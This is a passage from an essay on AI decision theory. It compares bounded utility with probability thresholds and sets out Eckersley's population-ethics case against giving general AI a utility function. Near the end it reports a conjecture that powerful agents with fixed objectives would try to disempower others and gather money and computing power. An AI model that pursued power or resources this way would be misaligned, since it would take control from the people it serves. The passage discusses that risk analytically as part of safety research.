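| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

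A bound on utility limits the agent's loss at every probability. Ignoring promises less likely than the agent's own malfunction has no effect on those it considers even slightly more likely.

Razdan prefers the threshold because he thinks a ceiling is too restrictive. An agent that values every paperclip equally doesn't seem irrational, and choosing a ceiling to avoid paradoxes seems arbitrary. He also argues that a stranger could get around a ceiling by offering something that raises it, such as a longer life or more computing power. This is a problem only for some designs. AIXI's utility can't exceed its maximum reward times its number of steps, so an offer of more steps would raise its limit. But nothing a stranger could offer would raise 1 − e^(−N/K) above 1.

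He justifies the threshold by arguing that evidence can't make a hypothesis credible if it is less likely than a malfunction, because a malfunction would always explain the evidence better. But this is true only if a malfunction predicts the evidence at least as well as the hypothesis does. Suppose the agent watches someone flip a coin 40 times. Any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a trillion, far below the threshold, yet the agent should believe the sequence it sees. A malfunction could have produced any of a trillion sequences, so it doesn't predict this one.

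Razdan considers the objection that the agent would ignore serious but unlikely disasters, such as a nuclear meltdown. He replies that most such risks are far above the threshold and that specialists can analyse the others separately. His reply doesn't cover risks that an agent takes repeatedly. If each of its actions has a one in 100 billion chance of killing someone, the agent ignores the risk every time, and about ten people will die if its copies take a trillion such actions.

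He also suggests that a group of agents could safely consider smaller probabilities than one agent can. If three agents each malfunction with probability 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least two malfunction together is about 3 in 10 billion. This assumes they fail independently, but copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Eckersley's case against utility functions

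Eckersley argues that an artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, should not have a utility function at all, bounded or unbounded. His reasons come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, and they don't involve gambles. He uses impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. We can illustrate the simplest one with numbers for how well each person's life goes:

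1. In A, a billion people have excellent lives, at 100 each.
2. In A+, those people have 101 each, and another 999 billion people have lives barely worth living, at 1 each. The original people are better off and the new lives are worth living, so A+ is at least as good as A.
3. In B, all trillion people have 2 each. B is far more equal, and nearly everyone gains, so B is at least as good as A+.
4. In C, all trillion people have 3 each. Everyone is better off than in B, so C is better.
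5. But a large enough group with excellent lives seems at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, so A is at least as good as C.

These comparisons put the four outcomes in a cycle, so no utility function can represent all the comparisons. Arrhenius's condition for step 3 requires only that some number of extra people would make the step acceptable, and we assume here that 999 billion is enough.

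Bounding the utility function doesn't help, because it doesn't change how the agent ranks sure outcomes. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare ranks C, with total welfare of 3 trillion, above A, with 100 billion, whether or not its utility is bounded.

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should be uncertain about some comparisons. One way to build in this uncertainty is to leave preference gaps, as with the egg and the album. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must stay open, because if only one were open, transitivity would settle it from the others.

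Another way is to give each comparison a probability. The cycle above has four comparisons, and any complete ranking gets at least one of them wrong. The four probabilities of being wrong therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 25% or more. In a cycle of n comparisons, at least one is 1/n or more.

An agent with such probabilities could take the option most likely to be best when that option is clearly ahead of the next, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with certain and open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

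The second conjecture depends on how the agent uses its uncertainty. Suppose it is 70% confident in one utility function and 30% in another, and maximizes their weighted average. That average is itself a utility function, so the agent acts just like one that is certain of it. Money and computing power would also help with almost any objective, so not knowing which objective is right gives the agent no reason to leave those resources to others. In Eckersley's proposal, asking a person restrains the agent more than uncertainty alone does, and the agent asks only when no option is clearly best.
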